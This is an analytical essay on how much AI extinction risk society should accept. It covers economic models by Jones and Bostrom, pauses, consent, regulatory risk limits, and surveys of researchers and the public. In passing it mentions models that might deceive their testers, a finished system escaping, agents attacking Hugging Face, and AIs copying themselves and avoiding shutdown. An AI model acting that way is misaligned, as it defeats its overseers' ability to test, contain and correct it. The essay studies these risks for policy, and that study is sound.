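Jones builds these ideas into a model of a whole society. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and in the more hopeful version the death rate halves, so that people live to 200 on average. The danger comes all at once. When society adopts AI, everyone dies with probability δ. The cut-off is the break-even rule again:

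δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g₁, m₁)

U is the total wellbeing of everyone over time, g is the growth rate and m is the death rate. The label 0 marks a world without AI, and 1 marks a world with it.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 2 and current consumption counts as 1, Jones's formula for wellbeing simplifies to

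U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The 0.01 is the rate at which society discounts the future, after allowing for births. The first term is the wellbeing people would have with unlimited consumption, and the second is how far they fall short of it. Without AI, U is 325. Growth of 10% shrinks only the second term, so it raises U to just 342, and the cut-off is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, U rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%.

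| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and the average American is already most of the way there. Ordinary growth would also keep closing the gap without AI. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists usually assume a γ above 1. Still, a lawmaker who used this table to set a limit would be relying heavily on γ, which describes people's preferences. Raising γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the limit from 35% to 5%.

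Longer lives could justify much more risk than money could, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a chance of dying from AI. This is the best argument for accepting a substantial risk. But the model compares AI with a world in which medicine never improves. If ordinary research would also halve the death rate, only a few decades later, then the benefit of AI is getting the lower rate those few decades sooner. Drug discovery also may not need superintelligence, and the 2025 statement would not have restricted narrower medical AI.

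In a simpler version of the model, AI again brings 10% growth, but it now carries a risk of extinction every year it runs, and society can switch it off at any time. If the risk is 1% a year and γ is 1, society should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should never start running AI, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off. Nobody can currently tell whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, even though this could determine whether society should run AI for 40 years or not at all.

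Jones does not consider waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds pauses for safety work to the model. A coding error affected its original results on pauses, and the corrected version finds that pausing is sometimes best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Counting it as worse would lower his cut-offs.

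### What it would be worth paying to reduce the risk

Someone who is unsure whether to accept a risk can still ask how much reducing it is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified.

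He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at least that high.

The 5% depends on how much of the danger the spending would remove. If it removed only a fifth, it would be worth a fifth as much. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. That would be roughly $300 billion a year in the United States. The small field of alignment research probably couldn't absorb so much quickly, but the money could also pay for protection against engineered viruses. These were one of two disasters that Jones described to Dave Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school. The other was a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, perhaps without malice.

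This calculation is less sensitive to assumptions than the cut-offs are. Someone who thinks AI's benefits justify a 20% risk and someone who would accept only 0.1% should both want to pay to reduce a 5% risk to 4%.

### The cost of waiting

Refusing AI forever gives up all its benefits, while waiting a year gives up much less. By Carlsmith's test for ending a halt, a year's wait has to cut the risk from AI by more than the 0.75% of people, about 62 million, who die in that year and whom AI might have saved. For people now alive the bar is slightly lower, because nobody loses anything by missing an AI that would have killed her anyway. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about

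0.75% × (1 − p)

With a 20% risk, a one-year wait has to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points to break even. If a year of safety work cut the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the benefit would be more than three times the loss from waiting. If the work didn't reduce the risk at all, 62 million people would have died during the wait for no benefit. If AI could prevent only half of those deaths, the wait would need to reduce the risk by only about half as much to break even.

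Bostrom's conclusions favor much less delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die of something. He assumes that people would live 40 more years on average without it, and about 1,400 with it if medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Developing it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. Most of the added years are in the very distant future. If people discount future years by 3% annually, as they do in one version of his model, the limit falls to about 44%.

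He then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. In the version without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today will die decades from now, and the yearly death rate will stay close to 0.75% for the next few years. The table shows how much this difference matters when the starting risk is 20%.

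| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Risk at launch | Best wait if 0.75% die each year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 11 years | 6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 4.4 years | 1% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% | 1.8 years | 0.3% |

In the second row, a more realistic death rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years. The true figure is slightly lower, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. Bostrom's numbers therefore make a poor case for hurrying, but his broader point still holds, because even 11 years is far short of a permanent ban, and waiting makes no sense if safety research is making little progress.

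In his more detailed models, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he would move quickly until someone can build superintelligence, then pause before using it widely. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, safety work initially cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for a year, and then at 5%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months.

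Amodei makes a similar case for slowing down only once models are good enough to learn from. Bostrom's version is riskier because someone could steal the finished system, or it could escape, while researchers were studying it. Companies would also have to stop just when continuing looked most profitable. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including a military exemption that shifts the most dangerous work to the military. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

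### When future generations count

All of Bostrom's calculations concern people who are already alive. This is surprising, because his essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) helped persuade many people that the enormous number of possible future lives makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that this assumption practically determines the answer, and that living people care about the future too. He argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care much more about current citizens, and may even leave future citizens worse off by running up debts. Bostrom does not claim that his approach is the correct one all things considered, and thinks it could be part of a more complicated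 view.

The commenter's example shows that people value humanity's survival for its own sake, but not that they value it enough to give up their own chance of a much longer life.

Counting future people equally makes the best wait much longer, because the main drawback of delay is then the much smaller risk from other existential dangers. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for those dangers, the 11-year wait in the table's second row becomes about 29 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AI against those other dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish decision-makers should accept even more risk, which is worrying if a few executives make the choice.

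In Jones's model, with γ at 2, almost eliminating discounting lowers the cut-off for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, as one would expect with more future at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%. Longer lives mean more people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing counts that as an enormous gain over a long future.

The 91% figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Suppose instead that humanity could last a million years, that AI would make every year twice as good, and that refusing it today would only delay it by a century. Going ahead now would gain 100 ordinary years' worth of wellbeing out of a total of two million, so the break-even risk is 1 in 20,000. So someone who values the far future should be very cautious if a safer chance will come later, but much less cautious if this is the only chance.

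Some writers reject the idea that the far future should dominate the decision. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the claim that AI needs a different kind of analysis from war, medicine or housing. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they don't think public policy should rest on the argument from future lives. That argument, they say, would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to support the extra spending. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP comes from an analysis of this kind, which gives no weight to future generations.

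### People who did not agree to the gamble

Surgery endangers only the patient, who must consent to it, but a company that launched a superintelligence would endanger eight billion people, who would not all want the same thing.

Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch differs between people, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Jones's simpler model shows how much income alone could matter. With γ at 2, a person with average American consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. But everyone faces the same extinction risk, so people can't each choose their own level.

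In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He thinks most people would be baffled if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

That is a much stricter standard than the break-even rule, because a gamble can have a positive expected value for the average person while most people refuse it. But it still lets a majority risk the lives of a minority. A dying patient who wants to take the risk can also object that she never agreed to wait. Her claim is weaker, because most people think killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them, but it still counts, so long delays need a justification too, especially if they achieve little.

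### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators already tolerate more risk for people who choose it than for people who have it imposed on them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which developed its approach for nuclear power stations, tolerates a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Below about 1 in a million, regulators generally consider the risk acceptable.

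In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a safety goal that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, an increase of about 1 in 2 million a year.

The usual standard in aviation is that any single failure that could destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers derived this from experience. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. If an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures, keeping their combined rate to that level limits each to about one in a billion hours.

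These limits are far stricter than any that Jones or Bostrom calculates, partly because the benefits are smaller. If a life is valued at $10 million, a yearly 1 in 10,000 risk of death costs each person the equivalent of $1,000 a year, and few people gain much more than that from having a particular power station nearby. Supporters of AI can fairly say that a technology that doubled human lifespans would justify a looser limit.

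The rules for large accidents would be harder to meet. The British regulator considers the risk from a single site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the risk of an accident that killed everyone on Earth would have to be below about 1 in 800 billion a year. Kent's limit for colliders was stricter still. Nobody could show that any advanced AI met such a standard, so applying it would ban the technology.

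Industrial limits also work because inspectors can check whether they are met. Crash rates can be estimated from many millions of hours of airline flights, and nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves separately to estimate how often a combination of faults would melt a reactor core. AI developers have no comparable record or tests for estimating the risk from a model that might deceive the people testing it.

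### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way around this problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They want companies to state how much risk is too much. For example, a company might say that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They leave the numbers open and think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

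A risk threshold addresses what people care about, while a capability threshold is based only on what a model can do. A skill that is dangerous in a model anyone can download may be fairly safe in one that a company monitors closely. But Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide directly whether a model may go ahead. If the threshold is 1% and a company's estimate of 0.5% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. The company also has a strong incentive to favor the lower figure, and experts' own estimates differ widely.

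They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the annual chance of an engineered pandemic by more than 1 in 10,000. Specialists might conclude that a model would exceed this limit if it could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Testers would then check for that ability, which they can do far more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a pandemic.

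This is a sensible division of labour for misuse, where specialists can at least list the steps between a model's advice and a disaster. It helps less with loss of control, because nobody knows which abilities would push the chance of a takeover above 1% or 0.01%. The specialists would have to guess, and a company could pass every test even if the guess behind the tests was wrong by a factor of a hundred. Stating the risk threshold publicly would at least let outsiders challenge that guess, which they can't do when a company lists forbidden capabilities without saying how much danger it was trying to prevent.

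## What surveys show about agreement among researchers and the public

A government that would restrict AI once enough people agree it is too dangerous needs a way to measure that agreement, and so far only surveys provide one. Some surveys cover how large the risk is, some cover whether development should slow down, and a few cover whether it should stop. Journalists often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them.

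### How large researchers think the risk is

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2024 results were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises them, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the methods of the 2023 survey.

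| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| People invited | 18,459 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median risk | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median in 14 months overstates the change, since the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few responses can move the median a lot. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, just 51% of the 1,489 respondents had said 10% or more. If about two dozen of them had said 5% instead, the median would have stayed below 10%.

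In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the 2024 answers had a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is nearly right when it comes to a rule based on agreement. No more than three-quarters of the respondents put the risk above 1%, so a government that needed nine-tenths of them to agree could not act even on a 1% limit. If it needed only a majority, it could act on a limit of 5% but not on one of 25%. At 10%, the result would depend on whether the law said "10% or more" or "more than 10%", because 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more but no more than half put it higher than 10%.

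At least three-quarters of respondents gave a figure of 1% or more. Regulators would not license a power station or an airliner with a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Smaller surveys show the same spread. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of such a catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. Some said that nobody knows enough to give a number; in a survey that accepts only numbers, they would have to guess or leave the question blank.

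### How the question changes the answer

Most AI researchers worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) criticises the way AI Impacts frames its extinction question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that such wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

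A question about extinction does tell people that somebody takes extinction seriously. But UCL's question hides concern as much as AI Impacts' might inflate it. A researcher who thinks deepfakes are certain and extinction has a 10% chance could easily name deepfakes. Offering a list of answers also affects the results. In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers to pick the greatest risk of the next ten years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 37.9% picked human misuse, 28.2% effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% misaligned AI.

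The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nothing changed. A financial loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as catastrophic. This threshold helps explain why the result sounds much worse than AI Impacts'.

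Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The first group's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042, and the second group's by 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive to wording. According to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 edition gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

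### Who replies

In the survey AI Impacts sent out in 2024, 51% of the people who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but nine out of ten people invited didn't reply. The share among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of those who didn't reply would have put the risk that high, and about 95% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the result depends heavily on whether the people who replied were typical.

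There is some evidence that the researchers who responded were representative of those invited. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes some kinds of bias less likely, but within each group, researchers who were worried about AI could still have been more likely to respond. UCL's survey is no more reliable in this respect, with a response rate of about 4% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

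People at the leading companies are probably missing from the AI Impacts sample, because the survey invited researchers who had published papers and those companies now publish less. Some of them are very worried. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff were over-represented.

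A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how much self-selection can affect a survey result. Before the event began, its organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts, and the median answer was about 50%, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the two years between the surveys and to a change in the wording, but most people who attend an event on AI risk already worry about it.

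### Whether researchers want to slow down

Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 34% said that slower global development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Another 34% chose faster development, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous year. The options didn't include stopping.

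At least about a sixth of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and still didn't choose a slower pace. Some may think the benefits are worth the risk, as Charles Jones's model would allow if AI halved the death rate. Others may doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer, or expect a less careful country to take the lead. Most respondents, 72%, agreed on wanting more safety research, which companies could provide without slowing down.

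Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing the UCL survey, reported that four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. Researchers could reject "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with the present pace.

Cybernews asked about the pace of frontier AI much more recently, between 1 and 9 October 2026:

- 39.2% wanted to slow it
- 15.7% wanted a temporary pause
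- 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping. The two groups add up to 54.9%, but most of those respondents only want to slow down. With about 100 respondents, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the true share could be below half. That margin also assumes a random sample, which an online survey with no reported response rate probably isn't.

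The rise from 34% to 55% could reflect a real change of mind, because the Cybernews researchers answered nearly two years after AI Impacts' respondents, when OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slowdown. It could also just mean that different people answered a different question.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, came closest to asking whether the risk is too large. It surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% said the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The result is striking, especially because they answered before the summer's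 incidents. However, few of the respondents are AI researchers, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. Someone who thinks the race has become too dangerous may also want better safeguards rather than a ban.

Forecasters mostly agree that speed is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who make regular predictions about AI, and asked them for the chance of a deadly global catastrophe related to AI. In a slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In a rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers:

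| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. This is the best survey evidence for slowing down, although it doesn't quite test the effect of slowing AI deliberately. AI in the slow scenario may stay weak because the technology is hard, and a government that held back AI that was ready to advance might not get the same fivefold reduction in risk.

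### Why experts disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It had 11 worried experts in the field and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, exchange arguments for about eight weeks. Neither group changed its views much. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

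The Forecasting Research Institute's results differ from those of other surveys partly because of how it defined catastrophe. It counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. If AI took over permanently but kept eight billion people alive and comfortable, AI Impacts would count that as a catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute would not.

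Both groups used the same definition, so it can't explain why they differed. They also didn't seem to misunderstand each other. They looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds, such as whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to even one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

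The two groups' forecasts for the longer run were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world can change and how well people would respond. The sceptics expected slow change and plenty of chances to correct mistakes, and no single experiment can show whether they are right.

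These participants were paid and had time and access to the best arguments on the other side, yet they still expected to disagree in 2030. That is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until the experts agree. However, they made their forecasts in 2023, before AI agents had broken into any computer systems.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests another explanation: many of them don't know the arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field found that experts broadly saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent that people might not be able to control.

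Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concludes from Field's numbers that most researchers are unworried because they haven't studied the question. That may be true of some, but people may also read about AI risk because it already worries them. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study remained sceptical after hearing the arguments at length. Field also found that 78% of his experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some experts who don't know the vocabulary still think the risks deserve concern.

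### How to average people who disagree

A government that wants one number from a divided panel has to choose how to combine the answers. Take two groups of equal size, one at 0.12% and one at 20%, like the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The ordinary mean is

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%

The geometric mean multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0155, or 1.55%

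A law with a 5% limit would ban AI if officials used the ordinary mean and allow it if they used the geometric mean. The median would not settle the question either, because with two equal groups it could be anything between 0.12% and 20%, and adding one expert to either group would move it to that group's figure.

The ordinary mean is right for an official who thinks that one of the two groups has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be the one. If one group's estimate is 20%, the mean is at least 10%, however small the other estimate is. The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and tends to be wrong by some multiple, for example ten times too high as often as ten times too low.

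Both methods also reward exaggeration, as the table shows.

| Sceptics say | Worried group says | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.55% |
| 0.0001% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.12% | 80% | 40.1% | 3.1% |

If sceptics lower their estimates to one in a million, the ordinary mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls about 35-fold. If every sceptic said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others answered. Worried experts can distort the ordinary mean the most, quadrupling it by claiming 80%. A government should probably choose its averaging method before it sees the answers, and publish the full spread alongside the average.

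### What the public thinks

The best recent poll of Americans comes from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, it interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI is developing too quickly, a solid majority given the margin of error of 2.9 points. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Only 8% of adults said AI is developing too slowly.

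People can think AI is moving too fast for many reasons, so a majority who say so don't necessarily fear extinction. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A ban on superintelligence might not prevent that.

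Two other polls that month look hard to reconcile. A Public First poll for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September, found that 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most wanted to slow development and very few wanted to stop it completely.

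The polls probably differ because they asked different questions, not because public opinion shifted sharply within a few days. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, so people who wanted something in between had to pick a side or say they didn't know. CBS News offered slowing down as an option, and most respondents chose it. "Stop completely" also sounds permanent, while people expect a pause to end.

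| Survey | How large is the risk? | Slow down? | Pause or stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | 51% say at least 10% | 34% | Not offered |
| Cybernews, researchers | 64% find a major risk from self-improving AI within five years at least somewhat plausible | 39% | 16% for a temporary pause |
| Politico, US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Not offered | 48% for a pause |
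| CBS News, US adults | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most | Very few for stopping completely |

In each row, more respondents agree that AI is dangerous than support stopping it. No group surveyed had a majority in favor of a pause, let alone a ban.

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, France and Canada, with over 2,000 people in each country. InfoCom reports that across these countries and the United States, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, so American opinion is not unusual. In Russia, an online poll of 1,800 adults in early November asked whether fears of losing control of AI are justified or exaggerated. 18% answered "definitely" justified and 41% "rather" justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda reported the 59% total as "more than 60%".

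Older Russians were the most worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. AP-NORC found the opposite in the United States, where adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. The two surveys asked different questions, and a young person worried about finding a first job might well say "too fast" without fearing a machine takeover.

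### Wording and sponsors

The most lopsided results tend to come from questions where few people would reject one of the answers. In May 2025 an Axios Harris poll asked whether businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, or move fast and risk mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% chose to get it right. Few people want businesses to make mistakes with AI, and the question left out the drawbacks of slower progress.

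The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, puts support for "regulating or slowing" AI at 83%, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. That total includes people who want some regulation but no slowdown.

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, shortly before it published its statement against superintelligence. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. This poll is the most direct evidence on the "strong public buy-in" that the statement requires, and it suggests that Americans would accept a conditional prohibition.

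But the institute that wrote the question was campaigning for a prohibition. "Until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with, and the 64% combines people who would lift the ban one day with people who never would. AP-NORC, which had no campaign to support, also got 64% for "too fast", but the match is a coincidence because it asked about the speed of AI, not about a prohibition.

The sponsored polls still have some value. AP-NORC, CBS News and Politico, which have no obvious stake in a slowdown, also found that people who want AI to advance faster are a minority. The sponsored polls mostly add a figure for the size of the majority, and that figure depends on how the questions are worded.

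### How firmly people hold these views

In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asks how this belief affects people who keep using AI. People can consistently find today's chatbots useful and fear what comes later.

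Extreme answers are harder to take literally. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans, or about 45 million adults, said AI will *almost certainly* destroy humanity. If that many people really expected to die, AI would be a major issue in every election. Some of them probably meant only that they were very worried.

People may also worry about AI without expecting it to become very powerful. Portfolio reports that in 71% of the forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts did. But the public is far more pessimistic about AI's effects. In Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 2024 and published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public. People who see little benefit in AI give up little by supporting a slowdown, so some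 of the support for one could disappear if AI started curing diseases.

Support for slowing AI down might also weaken when people think about China. In Politico's poll, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead means taking risks, although 44% of Trump voters also supported a pause. But the AI Policy Institute found that 65% of respondents wanted American companies to slow down even if China didn't agree to. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI well, and that only 31% approve of how Trump is handling it.

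## How earlier technologies came to be restricted by agreement

None of the surveys found a majority of AI researchers in favour of a pause. But in 1974, eleven biologists persuaded their colleagues to stop certain experiments, although nobody had polled the field. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of a kind of organism that nobody has built yet.

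### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and copy the resulting "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, so a gene for a toxin or a piece of a cancer virus might spread from a laboratory into people.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to work with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 a colleague phoned him to object, and he put off the part of the work that worried people. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He picked six others for a one-day meeting.

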